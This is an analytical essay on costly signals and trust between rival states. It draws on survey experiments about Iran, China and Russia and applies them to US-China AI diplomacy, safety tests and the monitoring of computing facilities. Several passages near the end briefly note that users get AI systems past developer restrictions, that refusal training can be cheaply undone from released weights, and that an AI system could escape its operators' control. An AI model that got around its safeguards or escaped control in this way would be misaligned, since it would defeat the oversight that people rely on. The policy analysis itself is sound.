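| Distrustful, counts signals in full | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Distrustful, counts half their weight | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Distrustful, ignores them | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The distrustful observer who counts signals in full needs one more to reach the point where the undecided observer was. The one who gives them half weight needs twice as many for the same change in belief, and no number of signals will persuade the one who ignores them.

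A researcher who measures trust only once, after the signal, can't tell how much an observer discounted it. An observer whose trust is 0.25 after the signal may have started at 0.10 and given the signal half weight, or started just below 0.04 and given it full weight.

One possible cause of a low *d* is motivated skepticism, the habit of looking harder for flaws in evidence that contradicts one's beliefs than in evidence that supports them. Someone who believes that autocracies never keep their word has a reason to explain away an autocracy's concession.

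### Inspections in Iran

In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and agreed to admit more inspectors, and in return the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. A government that wanted a bomb soon would have been reluctant to accept these terms. But some of the main limits on enrichment lasted only 10 to 15 years, so a government willing to wait for a bomb might have accepted them.

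Americans disagreed sharply about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. That September, 58 senators, including every Republican, voted to advance a resolution against it, two short of the 60 needed. All the senators had seen the same terms, but the vote does not show how they read Iran's intentions. Some may have opposed the agreement mainly because President Barack Obama had negotiated it.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) used two survey experiments to study how ordinary Americans interpreted Iran's concessions. Trust in Iran rose most among respondents who needed reassurance least and did not rise among those least inclined toward international cooperation, so the concessions widened the divide in opinion.

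Kertzer and colleagues see distrustful observers' discounting of reassurance as motivated skepticism, and argue that the strength of a signal depends partly on who receives it. If so, when a government tries to reassure a rival, the people it most needs to persuade would be the hardest to persuade.

The widening gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because unbiased observers can also move apart when one of them starts near zero and so moves little at first. Suppose one person starts at 0.50 and another at 0.02, and both fully update on a signal with a likelihood ratio of 9. The first rises to 0.90 and the second to about 0.16, so the gap between them grows from 48 points to 74. A second signal of the same strength would shrink the gap by taking them to 0.99 and 0.62.

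This reasoning less easily explains why some respondents did not move at all. A rise from 0.02 to 0.16 is still 14 percentage points. An unbiased person would need a prior well under 1% to show almost no movement. Some Americans may be that certain about Iran, but Kertzer and colleagues grouped respondents by their general attitude to cooperation. A person can dislike international cooperation without being almost certain that Iran would cheat.

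Some respondents may also have used the question about trust to express their opinion of the Iran agreement, which was a partisan issue. Someone who opposed the agreement might have reported no trust in Iran even if their belief about Iran had changed.

### Deeds, words and complaints

The Iran experiments tested ordinary Americans' reactions to costly concessions. Two other studies tested experts' reactions to weaker gestures and to different kinds of gestures.

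In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) surveyed 813 staff of American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups and 551 members of the public. Everyone read about an unnamed country that was "not a democracy", had a fast-growing economy and was investing heavily in Haiti or the Dominican Republic. In one version, the country followed international norms for foreign aid by coordinating with other donors, hiring local workers and publishing what it spent. In the other, it broke these norms and its money mostly helped a few powerful people. Powers and Strange also varied whether the country's leaders said they were satisfied with their share of power in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund or demanded more.

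The table shows the share of respondents who called the country a threat to American national security.

| The country's behaviour | Think tank and advocacy staff | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed aid norms | 29.5% | 26.1% |
| Broke aid norms | 56.2% | 43.0% |

Leaders' statements had less influence than their country's behaviour. When the country followed the norms, a statement that its leaders were satisfied lowered the share of respondents who saw a threat by 14.9 percentage points in both samples, but it made no significant difference when the country broke them.

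About two-thirds of the experts favoured giving the country more influence in the major economic institutions if it had followed the norms, compared with 38.9% if it had broken them. Statements of satisfaction made no detectable difference to this support. Powers and Strange suggest that respondents saw no need to give more power to a country that had not asked for it.

These results show that a country can reassure Americans who know it is not a democracy. But the study included no democratic version of the country, so we can't tell whether the same behaviour by a democracy would have reassured them more. Respondents may also have liked the country for helping poor people, without thinking about what its aid policy revealed about its aims.

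Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, asked about China by name. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts were academics, think tank researchers and policymakers from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations. Respondents read a vignette about projects in Africa under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. In the vignette, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called concerns about the initiative overstated.

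In the control version, Wang gave no reason. In the others, he said one of three things:

- China was waiving and restructuring African debts.
- The initiative benefited everyone and could benefit the United States too.
- The United States also invested in Africa, so criticism of China was a double standard.

Respondents then rated how much the initiative threatened American interests, from 0 to 6.

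Debt relief lowered the rating by 0.50 among think tank researchers. The appeal to fairness backfired, raising the rating by about 0.23 among policymakers and the public. Lin and Ralston think that Americans who do not see China as an equal interpret a demand for equal treatment as a challenge to American primacy.

None of the three arguments reassured policymakers, who were also the most worried group at the start, rating the initiative 0.82 to 1.07 points more threatening than the other groups did. This looks like the pattern in the Iran experiments, where the people who most needed reassurance were the hardest to persuade.

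However, the sample of 255 policymakers, about 64 for each version of the vignette, was too small to show that. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on each effect would be about half a point. Debt relief could therefore have reassured policymakers as much as it reassured the researchers without the survey detecting it. The effect of 0.50 among researchers would also be close to the margin of error, since only 231 of them took part.

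Other results from the same survey suggest that worried people can be reassured. Security specialists saw a greater threat than other experts, yet the argument about mutual benefit lowered their threat rating by 0.50. It had a similar effect on Republican experts, who were also more worried than Democratic experts. But Lin and Ralston compared three arguments across many overlapping groups, so a few effects are likely to look large by chance.

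The debt relief message was also a less costly signal than it sounds, because although forgiving a loan costs China money, respondents had only a Chinese minister's word that it was doing so. The rating measured fear of one Chinese programme, which is narrower than distrust of the Chinese government.

### When people are reminded of the regime

All the respondents in these studies were judging non-democracies. To find out whether regime type changes how people read a signal, researchers have to vary how much respondents think about the regime.

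*How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism* (Han, Han and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment with American respondents. People who read a report about China's contributions to United Nations organisations saw China as less threatening. The effect disappeared when the report came with a video clip about China's authoritarianism. Han and colleagues argue that the clip led people to see the same contributions as an attempt to undermine the US-led international order from within.

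This is the most direct test so far of whether regime type changes how people read a signal. Most Americans already know that China is not a democracy, so an observer who follows Bayes' rule should read the report the same way with or without a reminder. If the clip changed what the report meant to people, they counted their distrust of autocracy twice, first in their prior and again in the likelihood ratio.

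But a signal's effect can seem to disappear even when the signal works as well as ever. Suppose the report lowers perceived threat by 5 points and the clip raises it by 5. People who get both will then see China as exactly as threatening as people who get neither, although the report still lowered perceived threat by the full 5 points. Testing whether the clip weakened the signal requires comparing people who saw both with people who saw only the clip. If the two groups see China as equally threatening, the clip has weakened the signal.

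The clip of repression may also have given viewers new information about how harsh the government is, rather than just reminding them of what they already knew, and they would be right to take that information into account. A clip about an unrelated Chinese failing, such as pollution, would help show whether authoritarianism in particular caused the change or whether any bad news would have had the same effect.

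An experiment on the International Court of Justice suggests that rivalry also matters here. Xiaojun Li, a political scientist, helped run a survey in which Americans read that one judge had cast a tie-breaking vote against the United States. They considered the court less legitimate if the judge was Chinese, but judges from other countries, including Russia, had no comparable effect. Russia is also an autocracy, so regime type alone can't explain the reaction to the Chinese judge. The study is about a court's legitimacy, not a concession, but it shows people judging the same act differently because of the country behind it.

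### Hawks and doves

A leader's reputation as a hawk, like regime type, can affect how people read a concession. According to a common argument, hawkish leaders are the best at making peace because their own voters trust them not to give too much away. In a 2022 article, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked whether the other side trusts hawkish leaders too.

Two samples of Americans, of 2,389 and 2,186 people, took surveys in the spring of 2021 about an imagined dispute with Russia over the Arctic in 2027. Respondents read that Russia was still not a democracy, that its president had a reputation for favouring either military or diplomatic solutions, and that the president had just closed either one Arctic base or most of them. They then said whether the United States should close some of its own bases. In one survey the United States started out stronger, with nine Arctic bases to Russia's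 seven, and in the other the numbers were reversed.

| Russia's gesture | Average support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| US stronger, Russia closes 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| US stronger, Russia closes 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| US weaker, Russia closes 1 of 9 | 18% | 3 points |
| US weaker, Russia closes 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

Doves did better than hawks in every row, although the 3-point difference is not statistically significant. Respondents were also much more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. The gap was 31 points in both surveys when Russia closed one base.

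Mattes and Weeks expected a larger concession to narrow the gap in perceived sincerity between hawks and doves, since a hawk has more to prove, but it did not do so significantly. When the United States was stronger and Russia closed five bases instead of one, a dove was still 28 points more likely than a hawk to seem sincere.

People still responded to the hawk's concessions. When the United States was stronger, closing five bases instead of one raised support for a matching move by roughly 9 points if the leader was a hawk and 5 points if the leader was a dove. We would expect this if people start with less trust in a hawk but give the hawk's actions their full weight, which in the earlier table means a low prior but not a low *d*.

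The results for a weaker United States show that a refusal to reciprocate need not come from distrust. When Russia closed one of its nine bases, many more respondents thought its leader was sincere if that leader was a dove, but they were hardly more willing to close American bases in return. Russia would still have had more bases than the United States, so many respondents seem to have thought that closing any was too risky even with a sincere partner. Their trust had risen, but not above their trust threshold. A government whose concession is not reciprocated may therefore wrongly conclude that the other side thought it was insincere.

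Mattes and Weeks mention several cases that fit their results. Mikhail Gorbachev, Willy Brandt of West Germany and Kim Dae-jung of South Korea were doves who started reconciliations with old enemies, while overtures to Washington from Fidel Castro and Iran's Mahmoud Ahmadinejad failed. But a few examples can't prove the pattern, and Beijing warmly received Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, in 1972.

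The experiments also show that people distinguish between leaders of the same autocracy. Every version described Russia's form of government in the same sentence, but respondents' belief in Russia's good intentions differed by about 30 points depending on who was in charge. Most effects of the word "democracy" in the survey experiments were far smaller, although those experiments measured different things.

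### When discounting is rational

People may be right to discount a rival's concession if an untrustworthy government would also have been willing to make it. This kind of discounting is hard to tell from bias.

Suppose again that a trustworthy government would offer to admit inspectors 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time, a ratio of 3. An observer might think an autocracy can hide its work from inspectors more easily than a democracy can. An untrustworthy autocracy would then have less to fear from inspections and might offer them 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.5, so even an unbiased observer would discount the offer by half.

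This reasoning explains very well what Powers and Strange found about governments' words. Any government can say that it is satisfied with its place in the world. The claim is hard to believe if the government is breaking the rules, and respondents gave it no weight in that case. When the country followed the rules, its actions matched its words, and respondents also took a claim of satisfaction as a sign that it was not seeking more power.

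It can also explain why the appeal to fairness backfired in the survey by Lin and Ralston. A China that wanted to replace the United States as the leading power would probably complain about double standards more often than a contented one. The complaint would then have a likelihood ratio below 1, and hearing it should make a careful observer slightly more worried. But a peaceful government that really was being treated unfairly would complain too, so the ratio should not be far below 1. An increase of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 6 is about as small as we would expect from this argument.

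The hawk's disadvantage can also be explained without bias. A leader's past statements about using force are evidence of what that leader wants, so people who had read them were right to trust the leader less from the start.

This explains only part of the video clip's effect. A China that wanted to weaken American influence would also have reasons to join and fund international organisations, so a careful observer would give its work in them little weight. But Han and colleagues found that people who had not seen the clip were reassured by that work. Unless the clip gave its viewers new information, at least one of the two groups misread the evidence. It may have been the group that felt reassured, since the clip could have corrected a naive reading as easily as it created a biased one. The experiment has no independent measure of how much reassurance China's contributions justify.

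The Iran result is the hardest to explain without bias. Inspections make it more likely that a cheat will be caught, so offering them is neither an easy concession nor an especially ambiguous one. Sceptics could reply that Iran had already begun building enrichment sites in secret at Natanz, which an Iranian exile group made public in 2002, and at Fordow, which the United States, Britain and France revealed in 2009. That is a good reason to give an offer of inspections less weight, but hardly a reason to give it none. It also does not explain why the people who gave it none were those who disliked international cooperation in general, an attitude that is not evidence of how well inspectors can search a factory.

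Even so, Kertzer and colleagues can't prove that these respondents were wrong, because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of an Iranian offer. Reasonable people can disagree about it, and some may have come to dislike cooperation because they think agreements with enemies usually fail.

The two kinds of discounting call for different responses. An observer who doubts a concession because it would be easy to fake should become more trusting when the rival makes it harder to fake, for example by letting inspectors choose which sites to visit. A motivated sceptic would find a new objection even then. Faced with such a sceptic, the rival may do better to aim its signals at undecided people, or to look for terms the sceptic could accept without trusting anyone.

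Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by showing the same people both friendly and hostile acts by an autocracy. People who think an autocracy's public behaviour is mostly staged should give little weight to either. Motivated sceptics would dismiss an offer of inspections as staged but accept a missile test as proof of hostile aims. An experiment could also randomly vary the rival's regime type and ask people how trustworthy the rival is before and after each act. If the regime label affected only the trust people started with, it would be lowering their prior. If people also changed their views less after a friendly act by an autocracy than after the same act by a democracy, even allowing for their different starting points, the label would be weakening the signal.

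## Which signals on AI could reassure Washington and Beijing

The American case for leading China in AI usually rests on the claims that democracies will use the technology more responsibly than autocracies and that the United States will be safer if it is stronger than its rival. Chinese officials need to know which claim matters more, because China can respond to fears about a particular weapon or kind of conduct but won't change its form of government to reassure Washington.

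Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google wrote in February 2025 that "democracies should lead in AI development". Taken literally, this would allow a democratic China to lead. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That goal concerns power rather than regime type, and it rules out a Chinese lead whatever China's form of government.

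In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that "a coalition of democracies" gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by limiting rivals' access to chips. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. A democratic China could join, but for the Communist Party the plan is a threat to its rule.

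Beijing may not see much difference between American company leaders and the officials who make American policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power when they discussed AlphaGo, the company's system that mastered the board game Go.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given a reason for an American lead in AI that is based on conduct. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using online. China could address this complaint, for example by prosecuting the attackers.

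Chinese statements reject both the regime claim and the power claim. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. Earlier that year, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of trying to contain China. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The next month, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

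Chinese officials present these positions as matters of fairness, but the positions also serve Chinese power. China has a veto in the UN Security Council but would have no seat in a coalition of democracies. Appeals to fairness may not help much in Washington, since the one Lin and Ralston tested made American policymakers slightly more worried.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

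Under Trump, the United States and China held a first AI dialogue as part of their September 2026 trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

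The two accounts use different names even for the subject of the talks. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It also called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

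On November 10, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

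Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as set for that month. The round may have taken place privately or as part of other talks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He then gave a narrower version, that neither side should launch a *major* military operation without a human involved. An air defence system that fires by itself at an incoming missile might break the first promise but not the second.

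The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. According to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, we can't treat it as a Chinese commitment. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

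Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A trustworthy American government might do this because it fears how the Chinese military would use the chips, but an untrustworthy one might also do it to keep China weak. Beijing can therefore learn little about American intentions from the restriction, except that Washington wants to stay ahead.

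The warmest signals in Shenzhen were personal. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This is trust in a leader, like Reagan's in Gorbachev, and it lasts only while that leader is in power. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts agreed in September as an attempt to make the relationship more durable.

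Ng also quotes George Chen, a consultant, who suggests that the two sides start with farm trade because it is easy and would build trust. In Kydd's model, an easy first step is often too small to be informative. China would be willing to buy soybeans even if it planned to use AI against the United States.

### How informative each measure would be

The table gives a likelihood ratio for each of several further steps the two governments could take on AI. The percentages are invented, because nobody has measured them, but the order reflects how much each step would set back a government with hostile plans.

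| Measure | Chance a trustworthy government takes it | Chance an untrustworthy government takes it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares that humans will make major military decisions | 90% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Agrees to an incident channel | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Publishes safety tests | 60% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Imposes safety rules on its developers | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Admits monitors to its large computing facilities | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |

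Even if the first four signals are independent, their combined ratio on these numbers is about 2.4, lower than the ratio for monitored facilities alone.

A declared limit on military use of AI is weak evidence of peaceful intentions because most governments want to keep to it anyway. An aggressive leader has as much reason as a peaceful one to decide personally when to use nuclear weapons. The other side also can't see inside a command system to check whether a human is really deciding or just approving the software's recommendation. The declaration may still be useful in other ways, such as giving officers in both countries a standard to plan around.

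A declared limit on *development* would require a much greater sacrifice. A government that stopped training models above a certain size would give up military and commercial advantages if its rival continued. But it could announce the limit and secretly keep training larger models, so the announcement is informative only if outsiders can see the computing facilities.

An incident channel would let one government warn the other that, for example, an AI system had escaped its operators' control. Setting one up is a weak signal of trustworthiness, because it requires little of either government and even an untrustworthy one would want to avoid an accidental war before it is ready. Using the channel is a better signal, because a government that promptly reports its own serious failure reveals a weakness to its rival and perhaps some technical secrets.

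A government could fake openness about AI incidents by reporting minor ones and hiding major ones. Beijing could catch some American omissions by reading the American press, but Washington has fewer independent sources in China. A government can also ignore a communication channel when it matters. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

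Published safety tests show how a model behaved under stated conditions, for instance whether it helped a user plan a cyberattack. Several Chinese companies also release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so foreigners can download them and repeat the tests. Publishing can embarrass a company and reveal what its models can do. But the company can leave out bad results, and its government can keep a different model for the armed forces.

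These tests also mostly measure whether a developer can control its model, rather than what its government wants to do with the model. They should do more to reassure an American who fears an accident in a Chinese laboratory than one who fears a Chinese attack. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would reveal even less, since each side could share its methods and keep its results secret.

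In Caixin, Abiri argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong. Foreigners can observe domestic rules of this kind fairly easily, by reading the law and watching whether regulators punish anyone. The rules also involve a sacrifice if they slow a country's companies. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that reluctance would make an American law informative.

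A government can most easily fake domestic AI rules by exempting the military or not enforcing them. Some rules also serve other purposes. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of AI service to the public, but the same regulations require the services to uphold "core socialist values". A government that planned to use AI against its rivals would still want obedient companies at home, so Beijing's control over them tells Washington little about its intentions. A law that also bound the armed forces would be a much stronger signal.

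Monitors at computing facilities could count chips, measure electricity use and perhaps identify when a facility is training a large model. This is the riskiest of the five measures for the country being monitored, because the monitors might learn commercial and military secrets. It is also the hardest to fake, though a government could train its most dangerous models at an undeclared facility or on chips rented in another country.

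### Promising not to use power one doesn't yet have

All of these measures reveal something about a government today. Patell and Guest consider what the United States would do later if it developed, well before anyone else, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Some people think such AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way on almost everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is likely to be possible. But if Chinese leaders believed it was, they might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that advantage.

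To make such a war less likely, Patell and Guest propose a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival ("trampling") even if it could easily do so. To critics who might oppose concessions to adversaries, they reply that avoiding a war with a major power benefits the United States itself, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning.

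The task is less demanding than it sounds, because a rival would be uncertain about several things at once. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then trample China. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%. If reassurance lowered the last figure to 25%, the overall risk would fall to 3%. If Chinese leaders would risk war only above 5%, that would be enough, even though they would still see a one in four chance that a dominant United States would turn on them. (These numbers are invented too.)

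Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four types by when the government pays and whether keeping its promise saves it the cost.

| Type of signal | When the government pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
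| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | Assets held by a third party and returned if the promise holds |

Sunk costs work badly here, and a small model shows why. Let *b* be what avoiding a preventive war is worth to a government, *g* its extra gain from trampling its rival later, and *s* the sunk cost of the signal. A restrained government has no wish to trample anyone, so the two types pay when:

restrained: s < b

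aggressive: s < b + g

If *b* is 10 and *g* is 50, both types will accept any cost below 10, but only the aggressive type will accept a cost between 10 and 60. A gesture in that higher range could then be evidence of bad intentions. Installment costs fail to reassure for the same reason, because the government bears them whether or not it keeps its word.

Reducible costs work better. Suppose the United States placed assets worth *d* with a third party and would lose them if it broke its promise. Even an aggressive government would keep the promise if *d* were greater than *g*, its gain from breaking it. But it is hard to find a large enough deposit. Patell and Guest point out that if AI makes a country enormously richer, a sum that seems huge today could seem trivial by the time it matters. It is also unclear who could keep the deposit from a state that dominated the world.

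The power shift problem also weakens "tying hands", or making commitments that would hurt a state's reputation if broken, because a dominant state might no longer care what other countries think of it. Yoder thinks power shifts make a rising state's good behaviour hard to interpret, but in this case the rising state is the United States.

A second difficulty is the type shift problem. Kydd's model assumes that a trustworthy state stays trustworthy, but new leaders can take office and existing leaders can change their aims, especially once they have much more power. Elections make such changes more likely in the United States, and secrecy makes them harder to detect in China.

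Patell and Guest's stronger proposal is the foreclosure guarantee, an action taken now that would make trampling very difficult or impossible later. American developers might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapons, or AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them against another country, even if the government orders it to. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would not need to trust American intentions.

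Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI won't help people design weapons. Users often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. An AI that refuses to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that help people design them, or help to build a successor that doesn't refuse. Preventing it from helping to build such a successor might mean making its goals permanent, which would be dangerous if developers had chosen the wrong goals.

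Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps for the near future. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Hardware built into chips might one day block certain uses, but its designers think it could take several years to develop. Regular diplomacy consists mostly of statements that an insincere government could also make, but it lets the two sides negotiate stronger measures and learn whether earlier ones have worked.

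Advocates of reassurance accept that no single step would be enough but hope that several together might be. This is plausible if the steps fail for different reasons, but less convincing for promises, reputations and model documents, because a newly dominant government could discard all three at once. Their best argument, about uncertainty, requires only that reassurance lower a rival's fear somewhat.

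### The same offer in two capitals

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government offers to admit the other's monitors to its ten largest declared computing facilities. Both governments think a trustworthy rival would make this offer 50% of the time. American officials think an untrustworthy China would make it 20% of the time, because it could hide other facilities. Chinese officials think an untrustworthy United States would make it 10% of the time, because journalists and investors would probably expose a hidden facility.

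| | Washington judging China | Beijing judging the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Trustworthy rival makes the offer | 50% | 50% |
| Untrustworthy rival makes the offer | 20% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.5 | 5 |
| Posterior | 0.38 | 0.68 |

If both have a trust threshold of 0.5, the exchange persuades Beijing but not Washington. Washington would also be persuaded if it had either Beijing's ratio of 5, which would raise its posterior to 0.56, or Beijing's prior of 0.30, which would raise it to 0.52. China can't do much about the prior in the short run, but it could raise the ratio by letting the monitors choose which sites to visit, including undeclared ones, since an untrustworthy China might agree to that only 10% of the time.

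The result reverses if the agreement has to outlast the present leaders. Suppose Chinese officials see a 70% chance that a trustworthy American government would have a trustworthy successor. They would then put the chance that both governments are trustworthy at 0.68 × 0.70, or 0.48, just below the threshold. If American officials see a 95% chance of continuity in China, and China has let the monitors choose the sites, their estimate is 0.56 × 0.95, or 0.53. That is above the threshold, so letting monitors choose the sites now persuades Washington but not Beijing.

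Even without bias, Washington may doubt a Chinese offer on AI because outsiders have trouble seeing what an autocracy is doing, and Beijing may doubt an American offer because a later president could abandon it. The better remedy for Washington's doubt is access that lets it check what China is doing. For Beijing's, it is a commitment that the next president would find hard to abandon, such as a treaty approved by the Senate.

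Washington and Beijing may also differ in how confident they must be in the other's intentions before they cooperate. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is ahead and that losing the race would threaten their rule, being exploited would harm them more than it would harm Washington. If they needed to be 80% confident, being 68% confident after a signal would not be enough to persuade them.

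### Does verification make trust unnecessary?

Many people hope to avoid this problem by relying on inspections. If a government would catch any violation, the argument goes, it doesn't need to know whether its rival is trustworthy. We can test this by adding a chance of detection, *q*, to the trust threshold. If a government that detects cheating early can avoid the harm, its expected loss from an untrustworthy partner falls from *L* to *L*(1 − *q*):

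threshold = L(1 − q) / [1 + L(1 − q)]

| Chance of detecting a violation in time | Trust threshold when L = 9 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

With a 99% chance of detection, a government could cooperate with a rival it thought was only 10% likely to be trustworthy, so the argument is right about near-perfect verification. But a 50% chance of detection hardly helps, and AI verification may be closer to that.

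Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of looking for something physical. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that a first bomb would take about 8 kilograms of plutonium. Its inspectors can weigh nuclear material, compare it with a country's records, seal containers and test dust for traces of secret work. An AI model is a set of files that someone can copy or alter without leaving any material for inspectors to measure.

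Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that there are no powerful ones it doesn't know about. The second is harder to confirm. Suppose monitors would catch 90% of violations at declared facilities but only 20% at hidden ones. A government that meant to cheat would use a hidden facility, so only the 20% rate matters, and the threshold falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. Better monitoring of declared facilities would not change this.

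Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of them and few companies can make the best ones. Tracking chips from the factory could therefore make hidden facilities easier to find. But both governments would have to reveal where their computing power is, including whatever their armed forces use.

Inspections also produce ambiguous results, which governments interpret according to their prior beliefs about the rival. Suppose monitors find an unexplained surge in electricity use, which happens at 20% of honest facilities and 60% of dishonest ones. A government that had put the probability that its rival was trustworthy at 0.8 would lower it to 0.57 and might ask for an explanation. A government that had started at 0.3 would drop to 0.13 and might withdraw from the agreement.

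Distrust can also keep inspectors out. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquakes can look like underground explosions, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by 1963 it had cut its demand to seven visits a year. Moscow, which saw inspectors as spies, offered two or three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both went on testing underground.

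AI monitors would raise the same fear of spying, perhaps a greater one, because what they learned about a rival's training methods could help their own country's developers. The Iran experiments by Kertzer and colleagues suggest that even a government that admitted monitors might not get much credit for it.

The test ban suggests starting with what each side can already see. Satellites can photograph a very large data centre under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, so each side could check a limit on building such sites without sending inspectors inside. But satellites can't show what the chips in existing data centres are doing.
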